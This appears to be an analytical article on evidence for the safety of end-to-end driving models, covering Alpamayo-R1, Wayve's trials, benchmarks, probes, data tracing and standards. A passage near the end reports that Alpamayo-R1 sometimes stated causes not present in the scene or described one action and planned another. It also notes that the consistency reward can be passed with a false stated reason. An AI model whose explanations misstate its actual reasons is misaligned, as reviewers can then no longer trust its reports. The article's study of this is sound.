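Alpamayo-R1's training history is unusually well described, and it shows how far back a driving model's data can go. NVIDIA used 80,000 hours of driving from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries. The model's core is Cosmos-Reason, an existing vision-language model that NVIDIA had trained further on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video. Of these, 24,700, less than 1%, came from driving videos. NVIDIA then added 100,000 driving samples and material from fields such as robotics, healthcare and logistics.

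Alpamayo's training data also includes output from other companies' models. Some of the reasoning examples came from DeepSeek-R1, and NVIDIA says Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and OpenAI's GPT-5 produced labels. If GPT-5 tends to mislabel rainy streets, for example, the driving model could learn the same mistake. A carmaker that adapts Alpamayo can document its own recordings, but to trace the rest of the data it would need records from NVIDIA and the companies behind those models. NVIDIA has released 1,727 hours of driving data, equal to about 2% of what it used for Alpamayo-R1.

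Human annotators did add ODD labels for weather, lighting and road conditions to some of the material used to train Cosmos-Reason. The written explanations that accompany 700,000 video segments are less useful as ODD labels, because they mention the weather only if it influenced the driving decision. Counting the explanations that mention rain would miss every rainy clip in which the driver behaved as on a dry day.

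### The developers' case

Developers accept these losses partly because separating perception from planning discards information. Elluswamy gives the example of a car that crosses into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle after the video shows that the lane is clear. A list of objects might leave out the puddle, and engineers would struggle to write a rule that weighs the puddle against the risk of entering the oncoming lane.

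Whole-vehicle tests also avoid the need to infer collisions from detector errors, which was the hardest step to justify in the coverage argument. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) points out that a vehicle-level safety measure is difficult to break down into pass-fail criteria however engineers build the system. The 3% limit on missed pedestrians is precise, but it relies on assumptions about braking and how misses cluster, which are unnecessary when testing whether the vehicle stops.

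The boldest claim is that broad training prepares a system for conditions for which nobody deliberately collected data. If this is right, an empty cell in a coverage table matters less than it would for a small detector trained from scratch. The model might handle tram tracks in the rain by combining what it learned about rain in London with what it learned about tram tracks in another city.

### Tests in new countries and cities

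Wayve's results support a weaker version of this claim. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, a model trained in the UK did worse at first in the United States, where people drive on the other side of the road. Its performance improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of US driving and 40-fold after another 400 hours, when it became comparable with its UK performance. Burnett (2025), in *AV firm Wayve shares findings from generalised AI US testing*, dates Wayve's announcement to 10 March 2025.

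If the 40-fold gain is relative to the first US result, the model was initially about 40 times worse in the US than in the UK. After training on British and American data, the system performed three times better in Germany, without local data, than it first had in the US. On the same scale, that would still be about 13 times worse than in the UK. More varied training data clearly helped, but it was far from covering a new country. The account gives only multiples, so the actual rate of human intervention can't be determined from it.

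Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes a larger trial, in which a single model drove in 90 cities in Europe, North America and Asia without retraining. Wayve had only sparse data from partners for 47% of the cities, and none for 14%. The vehicles drove for more than 10,000 hours under human supervision. According to Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, the number of cities had passed 500 by February 2026, with training data from over 70 countries.

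The 2025 account gives no rate of failures or interventions. Even if there had been no serious failure in 10,000 hours, the rule of three would show only that the rate was below one in about 3,300 hours, whereas German motorways have one severe accident in about 130,000 hours. The average city had 111 hours of driving, which with no serious failures would show only a rate below one in 37 hours. The trial is good evidence that the system can operate in unfamiliar cities with a supervisor, but not that it is safe there without one.

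A new city also does not necessarily bring new driving conditions. A dry afternoon in an unfamiliar Italian town may resemble the training data more closely than a snowstorm in London does. To test the claim about uncollected conditions, Wayve would have to withhold a condition such as snow from training, then compare failures in snow between models trained with and without snow data.

NVIDIA kept its test regions separate from its training regions. On difficult scenes, Alpamayo-R1's predicted path was on average 0.87 metres from the human driver's over six seconds, compared with 0.99 metres for a version trained without explanations. The score uses the closest of the model's six predictions, but a vehicle can follow only one. Both versions were tested in unfamiliar regions, so the comparison shows the benefit of the explanations, not how much performance drops in a new place. The separation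 applies to NVIDIA's driving recordings, so Cosmos-Reason may still have learned from pictures of the same streets.

### Why a benchmark score does not bound a domain

A benchmark score is an average over the scenes chosen for the benchmark, so a good score does not establish that a system can handle every condition its ODD permits. For end-to-end systems, Guan and colleagues add that the score may not measure driving at all. Many tests are "open-loop", meaning the model predicts a path for a recording but never controls the vehicle. A model can do well on these tests by relying on the car's own speed. If the human driver has already begun to brake for a pedestrian, a model that continues the slowdown predicts the right path without using the image. If the same model controlled a real car, it might never begin to brake.

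The survey's table of 20 representative methods and benchmarks lists real-road driving for only one, PilotNet, from 2016. The survey leaves out commercial systems with too few published details, so the table reflects research practice, not what Waymo or Tesla have done. The survey also cites a benchmark, Fail2Drive, that pairs familiar situations with altered ones. Strong models did much worse on the altered versions, a weakness their overall driving scores had not revealed.

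In a closed-loop test, the model controls the vehicle, usually in a simulator. In one such test, Alpamayo-R1 left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than a version that predicted only paths. The test consisted of 75 scenarios of 20 seconds each, or 25 minutes in total. Passing all 75 would show only that a system's failure rate on such scenarios is below 3.9%. If the scenarios were spread evenly over the nine combinations of light and rain, each combination would have about eight, and passing all eight would show only that the failure rate in that combination is below 31%. Other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did, and NVIDIA excluded events in which the car was more than four metres from its recorded path.

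Waymo is among the critics of systems that rely on end-to-end models alone. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that even the best models hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo competes with Tesla and Wayve, so it has an interest in this argument. Siddartha Khastgir of Warwick, whose group developed OASISS with Wayve, told Shirouzu that neither approach is inherently safer than the other.

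### Describing data by scenario

Developers can count situations, such as "a car cuts in" or "a pedestrian is about to cross", instead of labelled objects. This already works for organising recordings at driving scale. NVIDIA selected clips using 16 scenario types and balanced the number of each. Tesla uses triggers and small networks to pick rare events from its fleet's driving, and looks for cases where the model's prediction differed from what happened. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025) reviews models that can analyse and classify scenarios, although the labels these models produce would need the same checks as weather labels.

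Scenario counts can't measure coverage of rainy nights unless they are combined with ODD attributes. If one in 200 of NVIDIA's 700,000 segments showed moderate rain at night, that would be 3,500 segments, or about 219 per scenario type on average, though many could come from the same few drives.

The triggers also depend on what the driver did. NVIDIA marks the moment for "yield to a pedestrian or cyclist" half a second before the car slows or moves aside, so it marks no moment when the driver never notices the pedestrian, a case that a safety engineer would especially want.

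Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, propose choosing scenarios by their value to the model:

*value = a × risk + b × model's uncertainty + c × difference from the training data*

The developer chooses the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. As the model improves on a scenario, it becomes less uncertain, so the scenario's value falls. Selecting data by value is a sensible way to spend a labelling budget, but the resulting dataset won't have the proportions found on the road, and a high-value scenario may lie outside the ODD.

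### Testing the whole vehicle in each condition

The most direct substitute is to keep the strata and count failed encounters instead of missed pedestrians. In the pedestrian example, a tester would count how often the vehicle fails to slow in time in each combination of light and rain. As with a detector, a 0.1% limit needs 2,995 failure-free encounters in each combination, or about 27,000 for all nine.

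Repeating a test takes much more work for a driving model than for a detector. Engineers can run a new detector on old images overnight, but a recording stops being valid once a new driving model steers or brakes differently from the original driver. The team must then drive again or use a simulator, and a simulator requires evidence that its results match real driving.

Tesla uses a learned simulator to rerun new networks on old failures. In one example, an earlier version passed a bit too close to a pedestrian, and a newer one moved aside sooner. Rerunning failures this way clearly links a known failure to a test and a software version, but it doesn't measure how often unknown failures happen. Elluswamy called evaluation the hardest of the problems he described, because randomly chosen driving is mostly uneventful and building a balanced test set is tedious.

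Waymo has probably driven enough for useful estimates in many conditions. If 0.5% of its 200 million driverless miles were on rainy nights, that would be a million miles. But the total covers several generations of software, and Waymo's 2026 account doesn't break it down by condition.

### Probing what the network represents

Engineers can also look for signs that the driving network detects pedestrians internally. They freeze the network, record its internal signals for labelled scenes, and train a small model, called a probe, to predict from those signals whether a pedestrian is present. They then test the probe on new scenes, separately for each stratum.

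Suppose a probe finds 97% of pedestrians on rainy nights. This shows that the information is present in the network, but the planned path may not depend on it. To check, an engineer could alter the signals that the probe uses and see whether the vehicle still brakes. A poor result from the probe is also ambiguous, because the probe is itself a learned model with its own domain and may have had too few night-time examples to learn from.

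Elluswamy's demonstrations show that a production driving network can output objects and occupied space on request, but they included no error rates. Written explanations are weaker evidence. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that, after imitation training alone, the model could cite causes that were not in the scene or describe one action and plan another. NVIDIA reduced the mismatch between described and planned actions by rewarding consistency, which improved by 37%. But this reward checks the action, not the stated cause, so a model that writes "slowing for the pedestrian" and slows down passes even if it was reacting to the car ahead.

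### Tracing behaviour back to training examples

In principle, an engineer could find the recordings responsible for a failure by removing each one, retraining, and running the test again. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. If a model has learned from *n* examples, removing example *z* changes its error on test case *t* by approximately:

*change in error ≈ (1/n) × gₜᵀ H⁻¹ g_z*

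Here *gₜ* and *g_z* describe how the errors on the two examples respond to small changes in the model's parameters, and *H* describes the curvature of the average training error. A large positive value means the training example was helping. For a model of Alpamayo's size, with about 10.5 billion parameters, *H* would have about 10^20 entries, so engineers have to approximate it. The formula assumes training has settled at a minimum, which is doubtful for a large network. It also needs the training example itself, so a carmaker can't apply it to pretraining data it doesn't have.

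Xu and colleagues recommend a coarser method, a "version tree" that records which blocks of data went into each saved version of the model. If a team adds 50,000 rainy-night clips and failures on rainy nights fall from 6% to 3%, the new block is the likely reason, provided that nothing else changed and repeated training runs give similar results. A version tree wouldn't identify the clip behind a particular failure, but it would let a team reverse a harmful addition, and it requires only good records of the data the team controls.

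### What standards and law require

ISO/PAS 8800's dataset properties are easiest to apply to data that the developer can inspect. With a pretrained model, the developer would have to show that someone else's data have these properties. To establish independence, for example, they would have to show that no test scene appeared in pretraining. Abbaspour and colleagues found that KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo Open document traceability explicitly, but this documentation helps only with the part of the training that used those datasets. NVIDIA states that Alpamayo's explanations support safety work aligned with ISO/PAS 8800. The explanations may help a reviewer examine a decision, but they can't show that the training data were complete or independent of the test set.

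The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. If a driving system's core model falls under this rule, a carmaker can learn the main sources of the model's training data. The summary would not include how many pedestrians on rainy nights appear in that data.

The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles focus on the vehicle as a whole. Authorities assess the manufacturer's safety concept, audit its safety management and test the vehicle in traffic scenarios. A manufacturer can put an end-to-end system through this process without reporting a separate miss rate for pedestrians, but the whole-vehicle tests must then provide much of the evidence that would have come from a detector's results.
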